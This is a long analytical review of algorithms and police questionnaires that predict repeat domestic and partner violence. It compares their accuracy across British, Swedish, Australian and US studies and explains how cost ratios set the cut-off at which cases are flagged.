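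In Los Angeles, Berk and colleagues used a forest in this way to check the results of their tree. On its own training data, the tree correctly identified 66% of the households that called again and 56% of those that did not. The forest, measured on left-out cases, correctly identified 59% and 47% respectively. It flagged 282 of 517 households and caught 65 of the 110 that called again, while flagging 282 at random would have caught about 60. These counts suggest very little skill, although the researchers regard it as useful.

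Results were better for calls in which deputies found probable cause for a domestic violence crime. The forest flagged 160 of these households, including 14 of the 29 that had the outcome it was predicting. Random flagging would have caught about nine. This improvement would be meaningful if it held up, but it amounts to about five households. Both tests measured the accuracy of the forest, so the accuracy of the short tree, which deputies would have used, is unknown.

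If 12% of offenders re-offend, most trees in a forest will vote "no" for almost everyone, which is the same weakness a leaf's vote has. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) dealt with this by resampling in *Measuring the unmeasurable*. They had 3,759 partner-violence cases from Taipei in 2015, 4% of which had more than two reports that year. They set aside 500 cases for testing and trained each forest of 200 trees on 500 frequently reported cases and 500 others. They repeated the procedure many times and averaged the predictions.

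The averaged forest caught 88.9% of the frequently reported cases, and 48.7% of the cases it flagged were correct. Those figures are far better than any from the British police data, but there are reasons to doubt them. The label counts reports in the calendar year 2015, not reports made after the one being scored, so a victim's third report of the year could count as a "repeat" although the other two came earlier. Chen and colleagues do not say whether they kept all reports about one victim together when they split the data into training and test sets. If not, the forest could have matched test reports to couples in its training data. A test set of 500 would also contain only about 20 frequently reported cases.

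Gradient boosting also combines trees, but grows them in sequence. The algorithm fits each new tree, usually a small one, to the errors of the earlier trees and adds a fraction of that tree's output to a running total. This can find subtle patterns, but it can also fit noise if the model uses too many trees.

Berk and Sorenson (2020), in *Algorithmic approach to forecasting rare violent events*, applied boosting to repeat partner violence in which the victim was injured. According to the 2019 preprint of the paper, about 5% of the 22,449 perpetrators in the data had a repeat incident with injury. Boosting identified 67 of 144 such cases, but 92% of its forecasts of injury were wrong. About 8% of the perpetrators it flagged therefore had a repeat incident with injury, compared with about 5% of all perpetrators.

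Berk and Sorenson also used the boosted model to build profiles of the most dangerous perpetrators. They ran a genetic algorithm, which mixes and alters the characteristics of cases over many rounds and keeps the combinations that the model scores highest. This makes it possible to study a type of offender who is rare in the data. But the profiles are only as reliable as the model, and because 92% of its forecasts of injury are wrong, its scores are a weak guide to which invented offender is the most dangerous.

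Forests and boosted models lose the main advantage of a single tree, which is that people can read how it reaches a prediction. An officer can follow a tree with five leaves but not a model with 500 trees, so these models are called "black boxes". Software can rank the predictors by how much the forest depends on each, but Berk and colleagues noted in 2004 that statisticians disagree about what these rankings mean. A victim or defendant also cannot learn from a ranking why the score in their case is high.

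### Logistic regression with a penalty

Logistic regression, the method behind the German tool Lizzy, converts a weighted sum of facts into a probability *p*:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

The *x* values are the facts about a case and the *b* values are their weights. p / (1 − p) is the odds, so each fact multiplies the odds by a constant. In the British model for partners, a victim's recent pregnancy or childbirth multiplies the odds of serious harm by about 1.32, and the abuser's drinking at the incident multiplies them by about 1.13. If a case starts at the average risk of 3.6% and everything else is equal, recent pregnancy or childbirth raises the risk to about 4.7%, and drinking then raises it to about 5.3%.

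With dozens of overlapping predictors, ordinary regression overfits. The elastic net, a form of regularised regression, prevents this by charging a price for large weights. The algorithm chooses the weights that make the prediction error plus the following penalty as small as possible:

λ [ α Σ|bⱼ| + ½(1 − α) Σbⱼ² ]

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the balance between its two parts. The absolute-value part removes weak predictors by setting their weights to exactly zero. The squared part shrinks the remaining weights and spreads them across predictors that carry similar information, such as arrests and convictions. Turner and colleagues started with 97 predictors, and the elastic net kept 80 for partners but only 17 for relatives, among whom serious harm was much rarer.

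Eighty weights are too many for an officer to add up by hand, but anyone with the list can check a score and see which facts raised it. It is harder to tell what a weight means. In the British model, conflict over contact with children lowers the predicted risk. Turner and colleagues suggest that such conflict brings in other people who may protect the victim, but they warn that the weights show only correlation, not cause.

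Logistic regression has a poor reputation in some of this research, partly because of an unfair comparison. In Los Angeles, it identified only 10 of the 109 households that called again, and the researchers turned to trees. But they flagged a household under regression only if its probability exceeded 50%, while the tree used the five-to-one weighting. The equivalent cut-off for regression is one in six, because at that risk five times the chance that a household calls again equals the chance that it doesn't. The researchers did not report how many of these households regression would have identified at that cut-off. In Berk and Sorenson's data, no regression probability was higher than 0.27, so a 50% cut-off would have flagged no one. With a base rate of about 5%, a case at 0.27 has more than five times the average risk, and a police force would want to know about it.

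### Neural networks

A neural network extends logistic regression by adding one or more hidden layers between the facts and the prediction. In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of all the facts and passes it through a curved function. The output unit then takes a weighted sum of the hidden units' results and converts it into a probability. The hidden layer lets the network represent combinations, such as a threat that matters only when the abuser has recently lost a job, without a researcher having to specify them.

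Training a neural network starts with random weights. The program predicts a case, compares the prediction with the label, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over all the cases many times. A network flexible enough to fit complex patterns can also fit noise. A network with 23 inputs and only five hidden units has 126 adjustable numbers. None of them has a meaning on its own, so a network is even harder to interpret than a forest.

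In *Testing the Utility of the Neural Network Model*, Babcock and Cooper (2019) used neural networks to analyze questionnaires from violent men and their partners. They recruited couples through newspaper advertisements in a large southern US city and got complete answers from 72 couples. The men answered questions about themselves and the relationship, and the women filled in the Danger Assessment, a checklist for the risk of lethal violence. They trained the networks on 70% of the data and tested them on the other 30%, about 22 men. The network's AUC was 0.96 with or without the women's answers, compared with 0.81 for logistic regression.

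The networks' AUC of 0.96 measures how well they identified men who had ever been arrested, not how well they predicted re-offending. About 60% of the men had been arrested, but only 10% on a domestic violence charge. The men's questionnaire includes a scale for criminal history, and the Danger Assessment covers the man's past imprisonment, so the inputs already contained part of the outcome. Babcock and Cooper acknowledge that past arrest is only a stand-in for recidivism and call for a study that follows men forward in time.

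The reported figures are also inconsistent. Without the women's answers, the network wrongly classified 19% of the men who had not been arrested and 25% of those who had, so its overall accuracy must be between 75% and 81%. The paper reports 85%, which means the figures must come from different groups of men or different cut-offs. With about 22 men in the test set, each man changes the accuracy by four or five percentage points. The study shows that a network can fit a small set of answers closely, but it gives no evidence that networks predict partner violence better than regression does.

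### Six algorithms on the same couples

The studies above differ in their labels, periods and populations, so their scores cannot show which algorithm is best. Turner and colleagues compared six algorithms on the same data from about 60,000 British couples, using each to predict serious harm to the same victim within a year. They ran a separate comparison on about 24,000 pairs of relatives.

Two of the six use Bayes' rule. Naive Bayes measures how much more common each fact is among cases with later harm, then combines the facts as if they were unrelated to one another. The tree-augmented version allows each fact to depend on one other fact. Another of the six, the weighted subspace forest, is a random forest in which strong predictors are more likely to be selected at each split.

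| Algorithm | AUC, partners | AUC, relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with elastic net | 0.748 | 0.763 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.743 | 0.760 |
| Tree-augmented naive Bayes | 0.728 | 0.708 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.726 | 0.743 |
| Random forest | 0.722 | 0.712 |
| Weighted subspace random forest | 0.718 | 0.707 |

Regression performed best in both groups. Among partners, it beat boosting by a negligible 0.005 and the random forest by 0.026. *Beyond physical violence*, which used entirely different data from a German survey, also found that regression beat a random forest and two kinds of boosted trees.

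This is probably because police data of this kind contain few complicated patterns for a flexible algorithm to find. The predictors are mostly counts, dates and yes-or-no answers, chosen because earlier research had linked them to risk, and the risk tends to rise or fall steadily with each. Turner and colleagues also put the crime counts on a logarithmic scale before fitting the regression, so that a fifth charge changes the prediction less than a first. A tree would have had to learn that curve from the data, one split at a time.

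Too little data may also have held back the complex models. Serious harm followed in about 2,160 of the 60,000 couples. The published AUC for regression is an average over 500 random splits of the couples, each using half for training and half for testing. Each training half therefore had about 1,080 cases of serious harm for 97 predictors, or about 11 per predictor. Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning for violence prediction*, give a rule of thumb of at least 10 outcome events per predictor for regression and 20 for more complex methods. By that standard, the British data were sufficient for the regression but not for the forests, and a national dataset might narrow the gap or reverse it.

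Most other researchers have had much less data. Kozhevnikova and colleagues reviewed 40 black-box models for predicting violence of all kinds, including 12 random forests, nine boosted models and nine neural networks. Half had fewer than 10 events per predictor, and only six had more than 20. The reviewers rated 31 of the 38 studies as having a high risk of bias, mostly because of their data analysis. They recommend regression for routine records with a moderate number of predictors, and black-box models only for large and complex data.

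Research on crime in general has had similar results. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) compared black-box models with models that people can read, using pretrial data from Florida and Kentucky. The black-box models did not perform significantly better across 12 prediction tasks, which covered six categories of crime, each over six months and two years. Some of the readable models fit on one page as a table of points, much like ODARA. Both kinds of model were less accurate outside the place their training data came from. Kozhevnikova and colleagues list one case in which the AUC of a boosted model for violent crime fell from 0.85 to 0.69 in a different location.

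A police force with ordinary records has little reason to accept a model that nobody can interpret. The case for complex models is stronger when the data are not already in columns, as with the free-text notes that officers write after a call. A regression can use those notes only after a person or another model has turned them into variables.

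## How accurate the predictions are

The regression that performed best on the British data has an AUC of 0.748 for partner cases. Whether that is good depends on the alternative, which in many British police forces is the grade an officer gives after asking the victim the 27 DASH questions.

### Officers' grades

In 2019 Turner and colleagues tested these grades on 41,570 partner-violence incidents involving couples with no police-recorded incident in the previous two years. Serious harm to the same victim followed within a year in 5.6% of cases.

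| Officer's grade | Victims who suffered serious harm | Other victims |
|---|---|---|
| High | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Medium | 27.0% | 19.7% |
| Standard | 67.2% | 76.7% |

In 10,000 such cases, 560 victims would suffer serious harm. Officers would have graded 362 cases high, and serious harm would follow in 32 of them, compared with about 20 in 362 cases picked at random. They would have given the lowest grade to 376 of the 560 cases where serious harm followed. The AUC of the grades was 0.544, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

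The narrow definition of harm does not explain this result. The researchers repeated the test with 24 outcomes, which varied by victim (the same victim or any victim), type of event (any incident, any crime or only serious crime) and follow-up period (30 days to a year). The officers' AUC stayed between 0.524 and 0.547.

A logistic regression trained on the same DASH answers predicted slightly better than the officers did, with an AUC of 0.596. Officers gave most weight to the victim's fear and to whether the abuse was getting worse, but neither predicted much. Answers about the abuser's criminal record, drinking, drug use and mental health were better predictors, though still weak. The paper reports that the regression would find 10.8% of the harmed victims, against 8.6% for officers. However, its table of grades gives 5.7% for officers, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

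### Adding police records

Three years later, Turner and colleagues (2022) added records that police already hold. For each couple, their model combined the DASH answers and the officer's grade with details of the incident, two years of domestic abuse history, up to ten years of criminal history, and neighbourhood statistics.

For couples, the model's AUC was 0.748, compared with 0.567 for the officers' grades on the same couples. When the researchers removed the DASH answers, the grade and two related variables, the AUC fell by only 0.0001. For relatives, the model's AUC was 0.763, compared with 0.551 for officers, and removing DASH lowered the model's AUC by 0.0007. The strongest predictor in both groups was the time since the abuser's last domestic abuse incident, and risk was higher when that incident was recent.

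To measure how many victims a police force would find, which an AUC does not show, the researchers set the model to flag about as many cases as officers had graded high risk, roughly 4.2%. The model's true positive rate was 19.1% and its false positive rate was 3.6%. In 10,000 partner cases, 360 victims would suffer serious harm. The model would flag 416 cases, 69 of them correctly, and miss the other 291 victims.

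About one in six flagged cases led to serious harm, compared with one in 28 of all cases, so the flags could help a police force decide whom to visit first. The absence of a flag is much less useful. Serious harm followed in 3.0% of unflagged cases, compared with 3.6% of all cases, so an officer would have almost no basis for treating an unflagged victim as safe.

The model's probabilities were well calibrated overall. It gave 72.6% of couples a risk below 4%, and only 0.2% a risk above 30%. Predictions at the top of the scale varied more between training runs because few couples had such high scores. The researchers suggest averaging several regressions to make these high predictions more stable.

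### A problem with the officers' figures

The 2022 paper's most striking claim is that the model found 5.2 times as many high-risk partner victims as officers did. This relies on the officers' published true positive rate of 3.7%, but the published figures for officers are inconsistent with each other. With that rate and the published false positive rate of 1.9%, officers would have graded 196 of 10,000 cases (2.0%) as high risk, but they graded about 4.2% that way. Of those 196 grades, 6.8% would have been correct, about twice the published positive predictive value of 3.3%.

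The standard deviations suggest an explanation. The researchers averaged the results of 1,000 tests, and for officers the standard deviation of each measure is about as large as its average, as it would be if half the tests gave zero and the other half gave twice the average. All cases with a high grade have the same score, so a cut-off near that score might include all of them in one test and none in the next. If it excluded them in half the tests, officers' true positive rate in the other half was about 7.4%, their false positive rate 3.8% and their positive predictive value 6.6%. These three figures are consistent with one another and roughly with the 4.2% of cases graded high.

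| In 10,000 partner cases | Flagged | Harmed victims found | Harmed victims missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 416 | 69 | 291 |
| Officers, using the published rates | 196 | 13 | 347 |
| Officers, if half the tests flagged nobody | 393 | 27 | 333 |
| Cases drawn by lot | 416 | 15 | 345 |

On this reconstruction, the model identifies about 2.6 times as many harmed victims as officers do. The researchers estimated that the model would have identified 166 more partner victims in 2016, but the reconstruction gives about 126. The reconstruction is inferred from published averages, and the researchers could settle the question with their data. The model still has a higher AUC than officers, because AUC does not depend on the cut-off.

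### Weak questions or poor answers

Surprisingly, the DASH answers add nothing to the predictions, even though the form covers factors that earlier research linked to danger, such as strangulation and pregnancy. The answers may be unreliable. In the 2019 study, when the form listed no criminal history for the abuser, police records showed one in 52% of cases. When the answer was "not known", the abuser had a record in 76% of cases. Officers often fill in the form at a tense scene, and a victim may not know the answer or may not trust the officer.

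Better interviewing might therefore help. Turner and colleagues (2022) mention their similar work with Spanish police data, in which the police questionnaire did much better than DASH and the victim's pregnancy was the most useful predictor. Dyfed-Powys, a Welsh police force, trained its officers in domestic abuse and set up a desk that sends them the suspect's police history while they are at the scene. Caulfield, Gray and colleagues (2025) then tested DASH there on domestic abuse in general, including violence between relatives, in *The Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Harassment and Honour-Based Violence (DASH) Risk Assessment*.

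One study compared 62 people who went on to commit a "deadly" offence, such as murder, attempted murder or an assault intended to cause serious harm, with 432 people who had committed a single domestic offence in three and a half years. Officers had graded 25.8% of the first group as high risk at the previous incident, compared with 5.3% of the second. The AUC was 0.67, and it was 0.62 for a third group of 427 people with at least five incidents.

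These figures are higher than those of Turner and colleagues, but the design favours DASH. The groups exclude people with two, three or four ordinary incidents, who are the hardest to tell apart from those who go on to commit a deadly offence. Officers at the scene have to assess these people too. If 5.3% of the force's 9,201 one-time offenders had a high grade, about 490 high grades were followed by no further recorded abuse, compared with 16 that came before a deadly offence. Caulfield and colleagues suggest that the training improved the results but call this speculative, since they did not compare the force with others.

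A score based on five of the DASH questions predicted deadly violence with an AUC of 0.80. A score based only on the numbers of earlier offences and earlier violent offences in police records reached 0.82. The researchers chose and tested both scores on the same few dozen deadly cases, which inflates the results, and they call for a test on new cases.

Deadly violence is too rare for any risk grade to predict well. Thornton (2017) found that officers had graded none of 13 murder cases with earlier police contact as high risk. Across all deadly violence, they had graded six such cases as high risk and missed 89%. Over the same period, they gave high grades to 2,721 other domestic violence cases that were not followed by deadly violence.

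### Sweden

A tool can look more accurate for one crime than for another, even when it is predicting for the same people. In *Development and Validation of a Prediction Tool for Reoffending Risk*, Yu, Molero and colleagues (2023) used national registers to follow 27,456 people arrested for domestic violence in Sweden between 1998 and 2013. The victims included children, parents and siblings as well as partners, and the researchers could not separate these groups in the registers.

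One tool for predicting a conviction for any violent crime uses 14 facts, including age, education, earlier offences and diagnoses of alcohol or drug problems. Its AUC was 0.75 at one year. A second tool by the same researchers, for predicting another arrest for domestic violence, uses seven facts and had an AUC of only about 0.63. Both were well calibrated.

The strongest factors in the violent-crime tool help explain the gap. Other things being equal, men re-offended at 3.2 times the rate of women. The rate was 2.6 times as high for people with earlier domestic violence, 2.5 times as high for those with earlier violence outside the home, and 2.2 times as high for those with a past prison sentence. These factors help identify people who are violent in many settings, but they are less useful for predicting which of the people arrested will attack a family member again. Yu and colleagues point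 out that the registers contain no information about the quality of the relationship.

A probation service that wants to prevent all violence can reasonably use the 0.75 figure. The relevant figure for an officer planning protection for a partner is 0.63, which is no better than that of many questionnaires.

### New South Wales

Police in New South Wales use the DVSAT questionnaire, which classes a victim as "at serious threat" if the answer to at least 12 of its 25 questions is "yes". An earlier evaluation of 24,462 victims found that this rule did no better than chance. In *Improving police risk assessment of intimate partner violence*, Leung and Trimboli (2022) looked for a replacement using 234,454 incidents between partners. They trained their models on incidents from 2016 and 2017 and tested the best one on incidents from 2018.

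That model used 16 risk factors chosen by a national research body, some from the questionnaire and some from police and court records. It combined them with boosted trees, which slightly outperformed regression here, and had an AUC of 0.738. A version with an AUC of 0.734 used only five predictors, which were the number of earlier recorded incidents, earlier domestic violence convictions, pregnancy or a new baby, the victim's level of fear, and the abuser's drinking or drug use. The number of earlier incidents mattered most by far, and randomly shuffling its values lowered the AUC by about 0.126.

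The outcome was much broader than in the British study, covering almost any new partner-violence incident within a year, including breaches of protection orders. Such an incident occurred in 26.5% of cases. Of the cases the model flagged, 55% had another incident. The model flagged 29% of all cases that had another incident. In 10,000 cases, it would flag about 1,400, including about 770 of the 2,650 with another incident, and miss the other 1,880 or so.

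Most of the difference between the positive predictive value of 55% in New South Wales and the British model's 16.5% comes from the base rate. Flagged cases had about twice the average risk in New South Wales and 4.6 times the average in Britain, but this does not prove the British model better. With the New South Wales base rate of 26.5%, even perfect flags could have only 3.8 times the average risk, and the British model flagged a much smaller share of cases. Leung and Trimboli's models were generally less accurate when physical and non-physical incidents were counted separately, so the results are a weaker guide to the danger of injury.

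The researchers set the cut-off so that the five-predictor model would flag 10% of the 2017 cases, but the same cut-off flagged 13.8% of the 2018 cases. Support services with the capacity to help 10% of victims would have received over a third more referrals than they had planned for. One probable reason is that the average number of earlier incidents on file rose from 1.43 in the training years to 2.21 in 2018, which would raise the scores. The AUC hardly changed, so a force that monitored only the AUC would not have noticed the increase in flagged cases.

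### Existing questionnaire tools

Most questionnaires do worse than the models built on police records. Yu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that pooled 50 studies of 39 domestic violence tools. The average AUC was 0.65, or 0.60 after correction for missing studies. Actuarial tools averaged 0.66 and structured-judgement tools 0.58. Caulfield and colleagues list average AUCs of 0.69 for ODARA, 0.66 for the Danger Assessment, 0.64 for SARA and 0.60 for B-SAFER.

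Leung and Trimboli cite a 2021 review that gives a higher typical range, from 0.7 to 0.8. The lower range is probably the safer guide for police. Turner and colleagues noted in 2019 that developers had run most of the tests of their own tools, on small samples of mostly white men.

Police in the Australian state of Victoria replaced a form that had an AUC of 0.56 with a new tool built statistically from 24,446 family violence cases. The new tool had an AUC of 0.66 on other cases from the same year. It rated as high risk about three-quarters of the cases that were followed by another report, but also half of the cases that were not.

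### Why the figures cannot be ranked

Ranking these AUCs would be misleading, because an AUC also depends on which incidents are tested. In their 2019 study, the British researchers ran the same test twice on data from the same force, with the same grades and the same definition of harm, and changed only the incident that represented each couple. The officers' AUC was 0.544 with first incidents and 0.569 with incidents drawn at random. The officers had not become better at judging risk. A random draw probably includes more couples with long histories, who are easier to tell apart from the rest.

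This difference of 0.025 is as large as some reported gaps between algorithms. The choice of label can make a larger difference, such as the gap of about 0.12 between the two Swedish tools.

The length of the follow-up changed the AUC very little in either Britain or Sweden, but it does change the base rate and therefore the positive predictive value. In the Swedish sample used to build the tools, 5.9% of people had a new conviction for violence within one year and 13.2% within five.

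Accuracy also depends on who fills in the form. In *The Effect of Missing Item Data on the Relative Predictive Accuracy*, trained research assistants scored ODARA afterwards from threat assessment files, which included reports by certified assessors. An officer with ten minutes at the scene has less information, so an AUC based on those files may overstate the tool's accuracy when officers use it on patrol.

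### Testing a tool away from home

The most informative test of a model's accuracy is on cases from another place or a later period, because a model can learn recording practices specific to its training data. The studies differ in how close their tests came to this.

| Tool | Outcome | Test cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues (2022) | Serious harm to the same partner, one year | Other couples, same force and years | 0.748 |
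| Leung and Trimboli, five predictors | Any new partner-violence incident, one year | Next year, same state | 0.734 |
| Yu and colleagues, violent crime | Conviction for any violent crime, one to five years | Other Swedish residents, same years | 0.74–0.76 |
| ODARA | New physical assault | 200 men in Victoria, Australia | 0.68 |

Yu and colleagues call their test external because they divided the sample by where people lived, but all the data came from the same national registers and years, and they say the tool needs a test on newer data. ODARA has been tested in another country. According to Leung and Trimboli, its AUC was 0.77 on the Ontario cases used to build it, 0.72 on 100 new cases, and 0.68 for physical assault in Victoria, Australia. Its rules also excluded most of the Australian caseload, because only 23.4% of the 854 family violence cases reported in the study period involved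 a man who had assaulted a woman he lived with or had lived with.

Tests like this are rare in machine-learning research. Kozhevnikova and colleagues found that only three of 38 studies of black-box violence models tested them outside the original data, and only eight reported calibration. One of the three was the study in which a boosted model's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.69 in a different place. The reviewers do not recommend any current model for use. They excluded regression models and models that predict victimisation, so their verdict does not cover the British, Swedish or New South Wales tools, but the question of whether a tool works elsewhere applies to those too.

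The British model has not yet passed such a test in published work. It comes from one large police force that the researchers cannot name because of a confidentiality agreement, so other forces cannot easily judge whether their cases and records are similar.

*Predicting repeat domestic violence* reports that a 37-item questionnaire used by police in Canberra predicted poorly on 350 partner-violence cases from 2017, with an AUC of 0.60. Using only ten of the items raised the AUC to 0.73, but the researchers had picked those ten using the same cases. Police adopted a ten-item version, and *Improving police risk assessment of domestic violence* (Dowling, Wolbers and colleagues, 2023) tested it on over 450 new reports from 2020. It predicted repeat violence within six months "at least moderately well". Adding the victim's own judgement of the danger improved the predictions, though the researchers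 advise some caution in relying on it.

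## Weighing missed violence against false alarms

Lowering the risk score at which a model flags an offender reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms. A better model improves this trade-off, but someone still has to decide how many false alarms a police force or court should accept to avoid one missed attack. This number is known as the cost ratio.

### From a cost ratio to a cut-off

Let a false positive cost 1 unit and a false negative cost *c* units, and let *p* be the probability of violence in a particular case. The units need not be money. If police flag the case, they are wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is 1 − *p*. If they do not flag it, they are wrong with probability *p*, and the expected cost is *cp*. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

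1 − p < cp, or p > 1 / (1 + c)

If missing a violent re-offender and raising a false alarm are equally bad, police should flag only cases with a risk above 50%. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off falls to 16.7%, and if it is ten times as bad, to 9.1%.

The small tree described earlier had 200 cases with a risk of 25% and 800 with a risk of 8.5%. At a cost ratio of 10, police should flag only the 200. Flagging the other 800 would avoid 68 misses, equivalent to 680 false alarms, but would cause 732 false alarms. At a ratio of 11, the 68 misses are equivalent to 748 false alarms, so police should flag everyone. Any ratio between about 3 and 10.7 leads police to flag only the 200, so people who disagree about the ratio may still agree about every case. But raising the ratio from 10.7 to 10.8 would add 800 people to the list.

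*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a more general rule that also counts the harm that remains when a prediction is correct. A protective visit takes up an officer's time even when the danger is real, and it may fail to stop the attack. In the general rule, *c* is the harm that a flag saves in a dangerous case, divided by the harm that it causes in a safe one. Suppose that a visit does 1 unit of harm and an attack does 10. If visits always prevented attacks, a flag in a dangerous case would save 9 units, and the cut-off would be 10%. If visits prevented only half of attacks, a flag would save 4 units on average, and the cut-off would be 20%. A police force that can offer only weak protection should therefore flag fewer people, even if it takes the violence just as seriously.

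The rule also depends on accurate probabilities. If a model's estimates are double the real risks, a police force using a 9.1% cut-off will flag people whose real risk is under 5%.

### The ratio in the finished table

Researchers in this field often use "cost ratio" to mean the number of false positives divided by the number of false negatives in the final results. They adjust the training data until this ratio comes close to a target such as 10:1.

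The cost ratio can differ widely from the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In the worked tree, the best decision at a cost ratio of 10 produces 150 false positives and 68 false negatives, or 2.2 to 1, at a total cost of 150 + 680 = 830 units. To reach 10 to 1 in the table, police would also have to flag about 300 of the 800 lower-risk cases, picked at random. That would produce about 425 false positives and 42 or 43 false negatives and raise the total cost to about 850 units, so the decisions would be slightly worse.

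In Los Angeles, Berk and colleagues judged their trees by the ratio of false positives to false negatives. The tree predicting any new call had 181 false positives and 37 false negatives, and they took this ratio of 4.9 as a sign that their 5:1 weighting of misses against false alarms had worked. They built another tree to predict calls in which deputies found probable cause for a domestic violence crime, and weighted misses 10:1. It flagged a household only if police had been there before, the perpetrator was unemployed and the violence was getting worse. This tree had 88 false positives and 14 false negatives, a ratio of 6.3, and the researchers concluded that it gave misses less weight than the sheriff's department wanted.

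By the threshold rule, however, the tree made the decisions that a 10:1 cost ratio requires. New offences followed in 15 of the 103 households it flagged (14.6%), above the 9.1% cut-off. The rates in the three groups it did not flag were 3.0%, 3.9% and 5.6%, all below the cut-off.

Adjusting the training data can be a sound way to apply a cost ratio. A standard tree flags a leaf when most of its cases were violent, which amounts to a 50% cut-off. Elkan proved how to shift this cut-off. Keeping every violent case and only a tenth of the others lowers it to 9.1%. In the worked tree, the high-risk leaf would then hold 50 violent cases and 15 others, and the low-risk leaf 68 violent cases and about 73 others. A majority vote would flag only the high-risk leaf, as the 9.1% cut-off requires.

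As a side effect, the adjusted leaves overstate the risks, showing 77% and 48% when the real figures are 25% and 8.5%. Elkan gives a formula for converting them back, but recommends training on the original data and moving the cut-off instead, so that a police force can change the ratio without retraining the model. If the software trims the tree down to a single leaf because one outcome is rare, Elkan advises turning off or changing the trimming.

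### Who chooses the ratio

The Los Angeles sheriff's department could not say exactly how much worse a miss was than a false alarm, so Berk and colleagues tried ratios of 1:1, 2:1, 5:1 and 10:1, with the higher ratios giving more weight to misses. For new calls of any kind they chose 5:1, because the lower ratios produced far too many misses and 10:1 produced far too many false alarms. This is practical, but they chose the ratio after seeing its results, when it was supposed to be set beforehand.

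Philadelphia's probation department had a similar experience with a forest that Berk built to forecast homicide and attempted homicide by people under its supervision. Popp (2017), in *Black Box Justice*, reports that the department's leaders first chose a ratio of 10:1. In a test on about 30,000 people, the forest flagged 1,764, of whom 137 were charged with one of these crimes within two years. When the department began using the model, 10:1 put far more people in the high-risk group than its officers could manage. The department therefore moved to 2.5:1, although a missed homicide was as harmful as before. Under the threshold rule, that change raises the cut-off from 9.1% to 28.6%.

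A department with a fixed number of places could be more open about this by ranking everyone by risk, filling the places from the top, and working out the ratio its budget implies. If the last person to get a place has a 20% risk, the department is acting as if one miss were as bad as four false alarms. The public could then argue about whether four is too low.

Berk told Popp that police and probation need different algorithms because their mistakes have different consequences, and that the public has to decide on the trade-offs. A false alarm at a bail hearing mostly harms the accused, while an unneeded follow-up visit mostly takes up police time. But according to CEP, victims of domestic abuse are more likely to withdraw their statements when police workload rises. Accepting a ratio that gives officers too many false alarms could therefore harm other victims, and assigning a single weight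 to each false alarm leaves out that harm.

### What a 10% re-arrest rate would require

The arraignment study by Berk, Sorenson and Barnes (2016) is the best-known attempt to weight missed violence and false alarms differently in such a forecast, though it covers all domestic violence, not only violence between partners. It used 28,646 cases from January 2007 to October 2011, each followed up for two years. The researchers trained a random forest on 35 predictors, such as age, gender, criminal record and place of residence.

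The random forest had three possible forecasts: an arrest for domestic violence with physical injury, one without injury, and no arrest for domestic violence. Berk and colleagues set it to require strong evidence for a forecast of "no arrest", because many people think releasing a dangerous person is much worse than holding a harmless one. Forecasts of "no arrest" were right about 90% of the time. Making that forecast for everyone would have been right about 80% of the time, because police re-arrested about 20% of those released. The researchers estimated that if magistrates used the forecasts to decide whom to release, as few as 10% of those released might be re-arrested.

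That estimate applies only to people who would be released under the forest's forecasts. The researchers' summary doesn't give their number, but The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn professors use machine-based process to predict domestic violence reoffenses* (2016) quotes the study's figure. About 40% of those arraigned could be released, with only about one in ten of them re-arrested. The other 60% would have to stay in custody or be dealt with in some other way. The following table applies these rounded figures to 1,000 people.

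| | Re-arrested | Not re-arrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "no arrest" | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Forecast of an arrest | 160 | 440 | 600 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The forest's forecasts are better than chance. If magistrates had released 400 people at random, about 80 would have been re-arrested, twice as many as among the 400 with a forecast of no arrest. But the 1,000 people in the table are all people whom magistrates released, since the study could only follow those. Detaining everyone with a forecast of an arrest would put 600 of them in custody, including 440 whom police did not arrest again for domestic violence, or almost three for every person whose re-arrest it would prevent.

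The researchers also wrote that the method could avert "perhaps well over one thousand" arrests a year. The data contain about 5,900 cases a year, of which about 1,200 (20%) ended in re-arrest. Detaining everyone with a forecast of an arrest would prevent about 950 of these, but only if the detention lasted the whole two years, and it would mean locking up about 3,600 people a year. The number of arrests averted could be higher if some people were arrested several times, but it is hard to see how it could exceed a thousand without detention on this scale.

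In PhillyVoice's *Computers could help stop domestic violence, Penn study finds* (2016), Berk nonetheless said that fewer people would be in jail, because the forecasts would reduce both kinds of mistake. This could be true only if magistrates released many of the people forecast to be arrested. The researchers do suggest this, mentioning treatment programmes, probation with home visits, and a new forecast once the court knows more about the person. But some of the 160 would then be free to offend again, and the number of arrests averted would depend on how well those programmes worked, which the study did not measure.

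PhillyVoice notes that no court had used the forecasts, so the reduction in repeat violence was a calculation from past cases. Two University of Pennsylvania sites wrongly reported it as something that had already happened. Penn Arts and Sciences' *Machine Learning Can Help Prevent Repeat Domestic Violence Offenses* (2016) states that the method "prevented more than 1,000 domestic violence arrests in one year", and Omnia reported that arraignment decisions made with machine learning had cut new incidents by half.

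### Ten to one in Manchester

In Grogger and colleagues' Manchester test set of 16,203 partner calls, 1,917 were followed by recorded violence within a year. Officers had graded 1,380 of the calls as high risk. They missed 1,702 of the violent cases (88.8%), and 84.4% of the calls they graded high were not followed by recorded violence. The high grade may have prevented violence in some of those cases by bringing protection.

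When false positives and false negatives counted equally, the models were of no use. The regression on DASH answers flagged no calls, and the random forest flagged ten, three of them correctly. The researchers then retrained both models with fewer non-violent cases, aiming for 5, 10 and 15 false positives per false negative. They offered these ratios only as illustrations. At 10:1, the forest missed 634 violent cases, while officers missed 1,702. Grogger and colleagues estimate that this would mean 2,465 fewer misses a year across the force.

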